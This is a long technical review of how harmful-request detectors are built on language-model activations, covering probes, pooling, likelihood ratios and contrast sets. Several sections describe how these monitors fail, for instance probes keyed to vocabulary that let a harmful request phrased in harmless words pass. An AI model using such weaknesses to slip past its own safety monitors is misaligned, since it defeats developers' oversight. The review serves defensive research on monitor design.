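# Drawing the boundaries of harmful regions in a language model's activation space: distance, density, clustering and linear probes

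## What it means to mark out a harmful region

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The model turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and transforms that list step by step to produce a prediction. Each activation can be treated as a point in a space, with the numbers as its coordinates. Requests for help with something harmful often produce activations in different parts of this space from those of ordinary requests. A harmful region is the part of the space that a fitted rule assigns to harmful inputs.

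Such rules serve two main purposes. Developers use them to monitor a deployed model, which already computes the activations for every request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind now runs detectors of this kind in its Gemini models. Auditors want to use the rules to draw conclusions about inputs that nobody has tried yet.

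The usual audit for misuse is red-teaming, in which people or programs write attacks, send them to the model and count how many succeed. The result is a list. As Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, point out, a clean list shows the absence of the attacks somebody tried and leaves all other attacks open. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts numbers on the limit. If a model gives no harmful reply to 520 independent test prompts, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, for prompts drawn the way those 520 were. For prompts drawn in some other way the result sets no upper limit at all, because the failures may all sit in a corner that the test hardly touched and that users visit every day. Kaur also compared two standard attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the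 benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. (The queries were ordinary ones. How far the benchmarks lie from real attacks is unknown, for want of a large public collection of real attacks.)

An auditor needs an assumption to draw conclusions about untested inputs from tested ones. When the auditor marks out a harmful region, the assumption is that any input whose activation falls inside it is harmful, even if nobody has sent that input before. This is a stronger claim than a list of successful attacks makes. The region may include harmless inputs and leave out harmful ones, but anyone with new labelled inputs can check for both errors.

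### From a text to one vector

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every token's vector, based partly on the vectors of other tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the activation at a given layer and token position as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the processing blocks up to and including that layer.

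An activation with 4,096 entries is one point in a 4,096-dimensional space, the activation space of that layer. Common sizes run from 768 to 5,120 dimensions. Mohammad's *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* gives the example of a model with 32 layers of width 4,096. A model of that size produces 3,200 such points for a prompt of 100 tokens. Most methods for drawing a boundary need exactly one point per input, so the person drawing it has to pick a layer and then either pick a token or combine several.

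Researchers usually take the activation from the last token. In models that generate text, a token's activation can draw only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole input. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reply. That activation reflects what the model has computed about the request, so a boundary fitted there separates kinds of request. A boundary fitted on the last token of the reply would differ because that activation can also reflect what the model wrote.

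Instead of using a single token, one can pool across tokens, either by averaging the activations over all of them or by computing a score for each and keeping the largest. Averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long text. Taking the maximum can flag a harmless text because of one odd token, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) averages over neighbouring tokens before making any decision.

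### Scores, thresholds and errors

We can judge a choice of layer or pooling by the errors it leads to. Nearly every method turns an activation into a single number, the score, which should be higher for harmful inputs. A decision rule then flags any input that scores above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

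Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge a score without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful input scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged.

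A score with a high AUROC can still yield a rule that is of little use in practice. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. A rule with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. This is why David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% alongside the AUROC. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they weight the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

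### How much the layer and the pooling matter

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of layers in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. They fitted the same kind of simple classifier at every layer of several models and measured how well each one separated safe from unsafe prompts. On social-media prompts in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, the AUROC was 0.52 at layer 0, where tokens have only their initial vectors. It rose to 0.92 at layers 13 and 14, about halfway up, and ended at 0.89 in the last layer. A boundary fitted near the bottom can therefore be barely better than guessing, while one fitted somewhat above or below the best layer works almost as well as the best. Sadeghi and Becker found the same plateau for truthfulness, sentiment and whether a model can answer a question. From three eighths of the depth upward,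 the AUROC for each varied by at most 0.04.

For harmful prompts, a harm score computed from the last token rises steadily with depth, while for benign prompts it stays flat or oscillates. Mohammad suggests that the climb occurs because the surface form of a request is present in early layers and its intent forms in later ones. Some detectors include the choice of layer in their method. For example, Representational Contrastive Scoring works at a single safety-critical layer, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026).

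The method of pooling a probe's per-token results can matter far more than the choice of layer. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then pooled its per-token results in two ways. The hard test used very long prompts, with an attack placed before, after or within large amounts of harmless code.

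| Pooling of the same linear probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |

Plain averaging diluted the attack among the surrounding code until it was almost undetectable. Taking the maximum of a moving average caught nearly all of the attacks, but it raised more false alarms than all but a few services could tolerate. The increase was even larger on harmless multi-turn conversations about security, where the false alarm rate rose from 8.2% to 75.4%.

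The ranking can reverse on short texts. Sadeghi and Becker compared pooling methods for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all six cases, taking the maximum over tokens gave an AUROC 0.04 to 0.10 lower than using the last token, partly because they had fitted the direction on last tokens only and then applied it to every token. Averaging made little difference for sentiment, which is spread over a whole review, and gave slightly worse results for truthfulness. The best method seems to depend on how long the inputs are and how much of each input is harmful.

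The boundary also depends on the text around the input. David and Fomin appended a short instruction to classify the request and took the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised the AUROC by up to about 0.04 on attack datasets kept out of training, with the model and the request unchanged. A boundary is therefore specific to a model, layer, pooling method and way of presenting the input, and it needs to be tested again before it is used with a different combination.

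### Three things called a harmful region

Even when every input is a single point, people use "harmful region" to mean three different things. A small invented example shows the differences, and later sections use it to compare methods. It has two dimensions instead of thousands, and two classes of points. Both classes are Gaussian, which means that each forms a cloud that is densest at its mean and thins out in the shape of a bell curve.

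The harmless points have a mean of (0, 0) and a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. Variance is the average squared deviation from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical spread, which here is 3 units horizontally and 1 unit vertically, so the harmless points form a wide, flat oval. The harmful points have a mean of (4, 3) and a variance of 1 in both directions, so they form a compact, round cloud above the right-hand part of the oval.

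The example includes two test points. P = (6, 0) is an ordinary harmless input at the edge of its class, two standard deviations from the harmless mean. In straight-line distance, it is 6 units from the harmless mean but only 3.6 from the harmful one, so it is a hard case for any method that ignores spread. R = (0, −8) is unlike either class.

"Harmful region" can mean everything outside the harmless data. The auditor fits a rule that describes normal inputs, then flags any input that doesn't match. This is the approach of out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the data used to fit the rule. It needs no harmful examples, and a rule fitted this way, to one class alone, is called a one-class method.

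Kezins and colleagues instead treat the region as a closed shape around the activations of known harmful prompts. Activations outside the shape are not flagged, however unusual they are.

In a third usage, the region is one side of a dividing surface. Ermellino and colleagues fit a flat surface between safe and unsafe prompts and count everything on the unsafe side as unsafe, at any distance from the surface. This is a two-class method, which compares each activation with both safe and unsafe examples.

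The table shows one rule of each sort applied to the invented classes. The oval contains 95% of the harmless class and the circle contains 95% of the harmful class. The dividing curve runs where the two classes are equally dense.

| Harmful region | Harmful points flagged | Harmless points flagged | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the harmless oval | 83% | 5% | passes | flagged |
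| Inside the harmful circle | 95% | 5% | passes | passes |
| Harmful side of the dividing curve | 97% | 4% | passes | passes |

All three rules correctly let P through, but they are based on the exact shape of both classes, which is never available to a real method. They disagree about R, and R's coordinates are not enough to determine which rule is right. R may be a new kind of attack or a harmless request in a format missing from the data. If an auditor refers to "the harmful region" without saying which of the three rules defines it, it is unclear what happens to inputs like R.

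### The likelihood ratio

The three rules have a common yardstick. Write p(activation | harmful) for the density of the harmful class at a given activation, that is, how thickly harmful inputs crowd around that point, and p(activation | harmless) for the density of the harmless class. The log-likelihood ratio is

score = log [ p(activation | harmful) / p(activation | harmless) ].

The log of the density ratio is positive where harmful inputs are denser, negative where harmless inputs are denser, and zero on the dividing curve. Among all rules with the same false-positive rate, the rule that puts a threshold on this ratio misses the fewest harmful inputs. This follows from a lemma that Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 and that *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) restates. Bitterwolf and colleagues add that the ratio ranks inputs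 in the same order as the best possible two-class classifier does.

For a point (x, y) in the running example the ratio works out as

score = 4x + 3y − (4/9)x² − 11.4.

The dividing curve is therefore a parabola that opens upward, with its lowest point near (4.5, 0.8), and the harmful region lies above it. P scores −3.4, so the harmless class is about 30 times as dense there as the harmful class. R comes from neither class. The harmless class would produce a point as extreme as R, measured against its own spread, about once in 80 trillion draws. R still scores −35.4, which looks like overwhelming evidence that it is harmless, because the ratio compares the two classes without measuring whether either one fits. The Neyman–Pearson guarantee does not apply to R, since it covers only inputs that come from the two classes.

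One-class methods use only one of the two densities in the ratio. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ranking inputs by the density of a single class gives the same order as the best classifier between that class and uniform noise. A method that models only harmless inputs therefore assumes, in effect, that harmful ones are spread evenly over the whole space. In the example they are not, and the rule based on the harmless oval catches 83% of the harmful points where the full ratio catches 97%, with slightly fewer false alarms. The one-class rule does, however, flag R.

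With a real model, nobody knows either density. An auditor has hundreds or thousands of labelled activations in a space of several thousand dimensions, and must assume something about the shape of the classes to estimate the density ratio, or just one of the two densities. Linear probes, Gaussian models, nearest neighbours and density estimates differ mainly in that assumption. The equivalences that Bitterwolf and colleagues prove hold for perfect estimates, and they warn that real estimates can approach perfect ones arbitrarily slowly.

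### Where the word "harmful" gets its meaning

A region of activation space counts as harmful because of how people labeled the examples that define it, not because of its geometry. Kezins and colleagues state that their sample prompts are the working definition of harm in their study, where harm means toxic language. Ermellino and colleagues hold that "safe" and "unsafe" are not fixed categories across domains and languages, and they fit a separate boundary for each. A region drawn from examples labeled "toxic" marks toxic text, and it would help identify requests for malware only by luck.

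The examples may also differ in ways their labels don't capture. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, averaged the token vectors of each prompt, taken before a small model's first layer, into one vector of 768 numbers. A simple linear classifier on these averages reached an AUROC of 1.0 on three benchmarks of harmful requests. The averages depend on which tokens occur but not on their order, so word choice alone was enough to separate those sets. A boundary fitted to such examples may well separate two vocabularies, and a harmful request in harmless words could fall on the harmless side.

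For two of their three models, David and Fomin's added instruction improved the ranking of inputs about as much when it asked the model to sort them into the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as when it named malicious and benign inputs. They claim only that their probe separates the labelled sets better on unseen datasets, not that it detects harmfulness as such.

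## Choosing the harmful and harmless examples to contrast

Before fitting a boundary, the auditor must collect a contrast set, the harmful and harmless examples for it to separate. The fitting procedure uses only activations and labels, so it cannot distinguish harm from anything else that differs between the two groups, such as topic, wording, length, punctuation or source dataset. If all the harmful examples concern weapons and all the harmless ones concern cooking, a boundary that separates weapons from cooking fits the labels perfectly.

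To see this effect in the running example, suppose the horizontal axis measures how sensitive a request's topic is, and the vertical axis how harmful the requested action is. (Real activation spaces don't have axes this simple.) The harmless mean is at (0, 0) and the harmful mean at (4, 3), so the classes differ more in topic than in action. The simplest flat boundary lies halfway between the two means, at right angles to the line that joins them, and flags every point where 4x + 3y exceeds 12.5. It flags 99% of harmful points, but also 16% of harmless ones. P = (6, 0), which now represents a legitimate request on a very sensitive topic, is one of the harmless points it flags. It misses a harmful request on an innocuous topic at (0, 3).

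Suppose the auditor finds, for every harmful example, a harmless one on the same topic. The harmless examples then have a mean of (4, 0), so the two means differ only in y, and the boundary becomes the line y = 1.5. The new rule passes P and flags the point at (0, 3). On the original classes, it catches 93% of harmful points and flags 7% of harmless ones. Matching lowers the detection rate somewhat, because topic carries information about harm, but it more than halves the false alarms.

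### Differences that nobody intended

Researchers often take harmful examples from AdvBench, a list of 520 direct harmful instructions, and harmless examples from Alpaca, a large collection of everyday instructions. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that end punctuation alone nearly separates the two datasets. The paper's fix was to strip end punctuation from every prompt before fitting, but this approach only works for differences that researchers have noticed.

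Most differences between harmful and harmless examples are harder to see. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, many of which were entirely malicious or entirely benign. A classifier given only activations identified the dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. When all of a dataset's prompts have the same label, a probe can predict that label by recognising the dataset rather than the harm. To measure the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin fitted a linear probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC was 0.912, against 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Datasets that contain both labels also showed a gap between the two kinds of test, of 12.5 percentage points.

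Fomin tried seven standard ways to correct for the source afterwards, but they changed the results on left-out datasets by only −1.75 to +0.7 points. One of them, deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best predicted the dataset, made the results worse, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some directions that identify the source apparently also carry information about harm, so an auditor has to account for the source when choosing examples.

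A probe can also depend on a handful of words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the scores of several probes to interpretable features inside the model. For a toxicity probe, two features in the first layer accounted for most of the signal, and one of them activates on strong expletives and slurs. This feature is a reasonable sign of toxicity, but it would also activate when a moderator quotes a slur to ask about it. A sentiment probe relied partly on a feature for superlatives, which also activates when the same words appear in a proper name.

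### Kinds of contrast set

A broad contrast such as AdvBench against Alpaca is the easiest option because it needs no new prompts. A boundary fitted on it can perform very well on similar material. With 100 examples of each class, Llorente-Saguer reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models, on a test that included harmful benchmarks not used for fitting. However, the two sets have little in common beyond being short instructions in English, so any of the differences between them may explain why they separate so well.

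When the harmless examples also sound harmful, alarming words no longer easily distinguish them from the harmful ones. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. OR-Bench is a larger set built for the same purpose, with 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones in the relevant subsets.

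XSTest can still be too easy. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) scored each prompt by the angle between its activation and the average direction of ordinary prompts. This score separated harmful prompts from XSTest's safe ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000) in three versions each of two small Qwen models. In all three versions of one model, the safe XSTest prompts were even further from the harmful prompts than ordinary requests were. A low false-positive rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a boundary will let legitimate requests through.

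Matched pairs also hold the topic fixed. Each harmful request has a harmless partner that is similar in form and on the same subject but asks for a different action. The benchmark JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 benign counterparts, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of each of 115 tasks. They built these prompts to judge models' replies, but the prompts are equally suitable for testing a boundary. Matched pairs take a lot of work to write and check.

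The remaining option is a reference set with many categories of both harmful and harmless examples. It relies on this breadth, rather than on matching individual requests, to keep any topic or phrasing from appearing under only one label. This works only if the harmless categories include legitimate work on the sensitive topics.

### A broad contrast tested on matched pairs

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) most directly tests whether a boundary fitted on a broad contrast can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. For example, a request to deploy a malicious program and a request to analyse one during an authorised incident response share most of their vocabulary, but a safety filter should treat them differently.

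The study covers five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, Schwarz took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, removed the end punctuation, and reduced each request to one vector by taking the maximum of each entry across its tokens. The score measures how far a vector lies along the direction from the harmless mean to the harmful mean. Before fixing the setup, Schwarz used another 100 requests from each dataset to choose the layer and the threshold, setting the threshold so that about 95% of the harmful requests in that sample scored above it.

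The broad test used the 320 remaining AdvBench requests and XSTest's 250 safe prompts. The matched test used 450 pairs in four groups, and the main group had 70. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every one. A request counted as harmful if fulfilling it would materially enable, facilitate or carry out harm; dangerous vocabulary alone was not enough.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked |
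|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 69% |

All five probes look almost perfect on the broad test, and at the same thresholds they block at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. On the pairs, they catch nearly all the harmful requests but also block most of the harmless ones. For Llama, 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the pairs scored above the threshold.

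The column of pair orderings shows that the harmful request outscored its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, so the scores do reflect the requested action to some extent. But scores also vary between pairs, and a harmless request in one pair can outscore a harmful request in another. This matters because a filter applies one threshold to all topics and scores each request without its partner. In every model, the middle 80% of the harmless partners' scores lay entirely above the middle 80% of XSTest's scores. A threshold set between XSTest and AdvBench was therefore too low, and it flagged most of the matched harmless requests.

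Moving the threshold only partly helps. Schwarz kept the scores fixed, chose a new threshold on some of the pairs and tested it on the others. The average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked) was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC was also lower on the other three groups of pairs than on the broad test, by 0.17 to 0.34.

Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" only for cases that meet several criteria fixed in advance, including an AUROC loss of more than 0.10 and an average error above 20% after the threshold is reset, each with 95% confidence. Three of the five models meet all the criteria. The evidence for the two Qwen models is mixed because their confidence intervals extend below the limits.

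A more flexible classifier does not solve the problem. Schwarz fitted three alternatives to the same 200 examples: logistic regression, which is a standard linear probe; a support vector machine with a radial-basis kernel, which can draw curved boundaries; and a small neural network. They blocked only 0% to 21% of the harmless partners, but caught just 20% to 67% of the harmful requests in the pairs. They had caught 92% to 97% of held-out AdvBench requests. Each threshold was suited to AdvBench, and the harmful requests in the pairs resemble AdvBench less than the held-out requests do.

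Logistic regression ranked the requests better, with an AUROC of 0.799 to 0.893 on the 70 pairs. With its threshold reset on matched pairs, its average error was 16% to 19% in four models and 30% in Llama. The failure therefore comes partly from the fitting method and partly from the threshold. Even so, with a threshold chosen on the broad data, only a few of the 20 combinations of model and classifier caught most of the harmful requests and let most of the harmless ones through, and they did so narrowly. The best, logistic regression on Mistral Small 24B, caught 67% of the harmful requests and blocked 7% of the harmless ones.

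### How much a word count can do

The accuracy of a probe on activations matters only to the extent that it exceeds what the words of the prompt alone can predict. The usual control is a classifier that uses the text of the prompt and not the language model. It represents each prompt by how often each word or short run of characters occurs, gives rare ones more weight (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to those numbers.

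Schwarz fitted two such controls on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests. They reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, so a probe result near 0.98 there does not show that the activations contributed anything. On the 70 pairs, the controls fell to 0.535 and 0.567, close to guessing, while the activation probes scored 0.701 to 0.860. The probes therefore detected something that word counts miss, though too little for a working filter.

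In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that probes for malicious prompts mainly rely on surface patterns. Their probes used the last token's activation in the last layer and were over 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets used in training. A simple text-only classifier was 84% to 100% accurate on the same combinations of datasets, and usually above 95%.

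They then fitted probes on one harmful dataset and Alpaca and tested them on AdvBench. Accuracy fell to between 0.4% and 43%, so every probe classed most of the AdvBench requests as harmless. This seems to conflict with the good transfer that Llorente-Saguer found between harmful benchmarks. One plausible reason is the form of the prompts. The worst results came from probes fitted on the ForbiddenQuestions dataset. If the harmful examples are questions and the harmless ones are instructions, a probe can learn to treat instructions as harmless, and AdvBench consists of instructions.

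Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so a request for how to make a bomb became a request for how to make bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. The pattern was the same when Dolly, another set of everyday instructions, replaced Alpaca as the source of harmless examples. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts to break the original sentence patterns, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

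The experiment shows that the probes depend heavily on something other than harmful content, but it does not cleanly isolate sentence form. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb". Some of the prompts may therefore read like misspelled harmful requests, and rephrasing them could have removed that oddity along with the sentence pattern.

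Wang and colleagues also report false-positive rates of 40% to 80% on XSTest's safe prompts, while the probes in Schwarz's study blocked at most 1.2% of them. The studies differ in training data, layer, pooling and threshold, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the gap. A result on XSTest therefore applies only to the particular probe and threshold tested.

When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on four of the same datasets. This suggests that the probes' weakness comes at least partly from how they were fitted. David and Fomin's finding that a probe ranks prompts better after an added instruction to classify them supports the same conclusion.

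### What matched labels recover

Fitting on matched pairs helps bring out a distinction that the activations contain but a broad contrast misses. In three of the models, Schwarz fitted logistic regression, the radial-basis classifier and the small neural network on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the rest. The AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995, and the average error was 4% to 11%. The same classifiers, unchanged, reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other groups of pairs.

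Text-only classifiers fitted on the 70 matched pairs also did well, with AUROCs of about 0.955, and Schwarz found that adding an activation score to a text-only classifier did not measurably improve the result. The pairs therefore still contain verbal clues to the label. Some clues are probably unavoidable, because requests with a legitimate purpose often state it. Others may come from the habits of the language models that drafted the pairs, or of the one person who reviewed them. The recovery shows that a linear boundary can separate these pairs, but not how well that boundary would work on requests from real users.

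An automated check supports the labels more strongly than it supports the matching of requests within pairs. A second language model, shown each request alone, assigned the same label as Schwarz 94% of the time. Removing the pairs in which a label differed changed the AUROC by at most 0.023. When shown the pairs, the same model classified the two requests as sharing a topic in 93% of pairs, but as having a similar form in only 72%.

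### What the covariance methods show

The most encouraging results in Schwarz's study came from two methods that were not fitted to the matched labels. The first compares the class means after whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has equal spread. The second makes a similar comparison using only the 125 nearest reference examples from each class. On the 70 pairs, the first method's AUROC ranged from 0.945 to 0.974 and the second's from 0.943 to 0.964. The first method also ordered the two examples correctly in every pair, in all three models.

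It is tempting to conclude that whitening breaks through the wall. But Schwarz fitted these methods on different data, a reference collection of 4,082 reviewed requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, of which 3,008 served for fitting. The main probes had 200 examples from two datasets. Several other things changed at the same time:

| | Main probes | Covariance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for fitting | 200 from AdvBench and Alpaca | 3,008 in 43 categories |
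| Input format | plain text | each model's chat format |
| Pooling | maximum over tokens | average over the user's tokens |
| Layers (Llama, Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B) | 10, 16, 19 | 12, 14, 14 |
| Whitening | no | yes, after reduction to at most 150 dimensions |

Schwarz states that, because of these changes, the gain can't be credited to any one factor. Results from other methods in the study suggest that a broad reference collection is not enough by itself. One method, which compared harmful and harmless directions across layers without whitening, used the same reference collection, format and pooling but scored only 0.792 to 0.909. Another, which first removed the main directions of variation among harmless requests, scored between 0.379 and 0.627. Whitening doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. In Fomin's comparison on left-out datasets, a method based on Mahalanobis distance was 5.8 percentage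 points less accurate than logistic regression. Separating the causes would require a crossed experiment that fits the whitened method on AdvBench and Alpaca and the unwhitened one on the reference collection, using the same layers and pooling.

The high AUROCs also overstate how well the methods work as filters. Schwarz set thresholds on 1,074 further requests from the reference collection, where each method caught 95% of harmful requests and blocked one of 479 harmless ones. At the same thresholds, the methods caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 13% to 26% of harmless ones. On the other three groups, they caught 56% to 91% and blocked 5% to 14%. These results are much better than those of the main probes, but they may be slightly optimistic because Schwarz picked these two methods for the threshold test after seeing how well they ranked the pairs.

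### Fitting on XSTest and changing the model

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses a harder contrast, fitting logistic regression probes on XSTest, where both classes contain the alarming words. Each test held out a whole type of prompt together with its unsafe counterparts, so that a classifier could not succeed by remembering their vocabulary. The best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, and prompt length alone gave 0.508. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 and beat the text-only classifier on every held-out type in all four models, so in this test the activations added information beyond what that classifier found in the words.

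The advantage shrank when Tsatsos applied the same probes to OR-Bench, whose prompts were written by a different method. The text-only classifier scored 0.640 there.

| Base model | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmful-sounding benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
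| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |

The last two columns use the probes' default threshold, an estimated probability of "unsafe" of one half. At that threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign prompts, which merely sound harmful. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so label errors may explain some of the disagreement. Using Alpaca instead of OR-Bench's benign prompts as the harmless test examples, with no other change, would give every probe an AUROC of at least 0.944. Llama's AUROC with the OR-Bench prompts was 0.669.

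Thresholds did not carry over from XSTest to OR-Bench. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because these receive lower scores than XSTest's unsafe prompts. The AUROC does not change when such a shift moves both classes together.

The study mainly tested whether a probe fitted on one model still works on another model trained from it. A base model is trained only to continue text. Developers then turn it into a chat model by training it further on instructions, or into a reasoning model by training it on reasoning written by a stronger model (distillation). Tsatsos fitted each probe on a base model and applied it unchanged to one chat model and one reasoning model derived from it.

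The direction from the mean safe prompt to the mean unsafe prompt had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe's score depends only on the activation's component along the probe's weights, so movement at right angles to them has no effect. If the classes were round Gaussian clouds of equal size and rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98%. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by comparable amounts, so the angle is a poor indicator of whether a probe still works.

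A contrast set may therefore remain useful after the model it was built for is replaced, but the false alarm rate needs to be rechecked on each new model. The transferred probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts on the distilled models, up from 29% to 42% on the base models, even though the AUROC had barely changed.

### Building a contrast set

These results suggest a procedure. It combines steps that different groups have used, and nobody has yet tested the whole.

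1. Write the labelling rule first. Schwarz's rule judges the requested action and allows "uncertain" as an answer, which keeps doubtful requests from acquiring a label by default.
2. Choose the harmful categories, and for each one list the legitimate work that uses the same vocabulary, such as moderation, research, prevention or authorised testing.
3. Reduce each harmful request to a neutral description of the task, and write both versions from that. Uppaal and colleagues do this so that the versions share their subject, level of detail and difficulty. A second model then checks the intent of every prompt, and they send failures back for correction one prompt at a time.
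4. Equalise the form. Both sides should have the same end punctuation, the same mix of questions and commands, and similar lengths. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds contrast pairs automatically, rejects a pair if the lengths differ by more than two tokens. The same author or model should write both sides.
5. Remove near-duplicates and have people review the rest. Uppaal and colleagues drop prompts whose wording overlaps too much with another's, and four annotators checked the final sets.
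6. Add ordinary requests and harmful-sounding harmless ones from other sources. A boundary fitted on pairs alone has never met an everyday question.
7. Divide the examples into parts for fitting, for setting the threshold and for testing. Both members of a pair belong in the same part, and at least one whole source should appear only in the test.

The review should not depend on how well the pairs separate. *AutoLexSteer* includes a filter that requires an AUROC of at least 0.70 on the target model. That makes sense for steering a model's output, but in a test of a boundary it would remove the difficult cases and inflate the result. Schwarz used no activation results in the selection for this reason.

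### Checks that expose a bad set

The easiest check is to fit and test a text-only baseline on the same split as the probe, along with a second baseline that uses only prompt length. If the text-only baseline does as well as the probe, the test cannot show that the probe responds to anything beyond the words. The auditor should also run the comparison on a dataset not used for fitting, because the margin between probe and baseline can differ across datasets. For Llama, Tsatsos found a margin of 0.18 on XSTest but only 0.03 on OR-Bench.

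To test the procedure, the auditor assigns the labels at random and repeats every step, including the choice of layer. The AUROC on held-out examples should then average 0.5. A higher average suggests that test labels influenced some choice, for instance because the auditor picked the layer that did best on the test set. Accuracy on the fitting examples is uninformative, because with 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always reproduce any labelling perfectly. Shuffling cannot reveal whether harm is confounded with topic or source in the original examples, because it breaks the label's link to all three.

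A different shuffle tests how closely matched pairs are matched. Schwarz kept the scores and labels but randomly swapped the harmless partners within each category. For Llama, the share of correctly ordered pairs fell from 83% with the true partners to 71% with random ones. For Qwen 2.5 32B, it fell only from 93% to 88%, a drop at the edge of what chance would produce. If swapping partners makes no difference, the original pairs are probably no more closely matched than any two requests from the same category.

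The check most likely to change an auditor's mind is to replace the harmless examples with ones from a second source, while keeping the probe, threshold and harmful examples fixed. The new examples should be close to the harmful topics, because another set of everyday instructions may share the weakness of the first, as Dolly and Alpaca did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The auditor should compare false-positive rates as well as AUROCs. At the same threshold, Schwarz's probe for Llama blocked none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts but 69 of 70 matched safe prompts.

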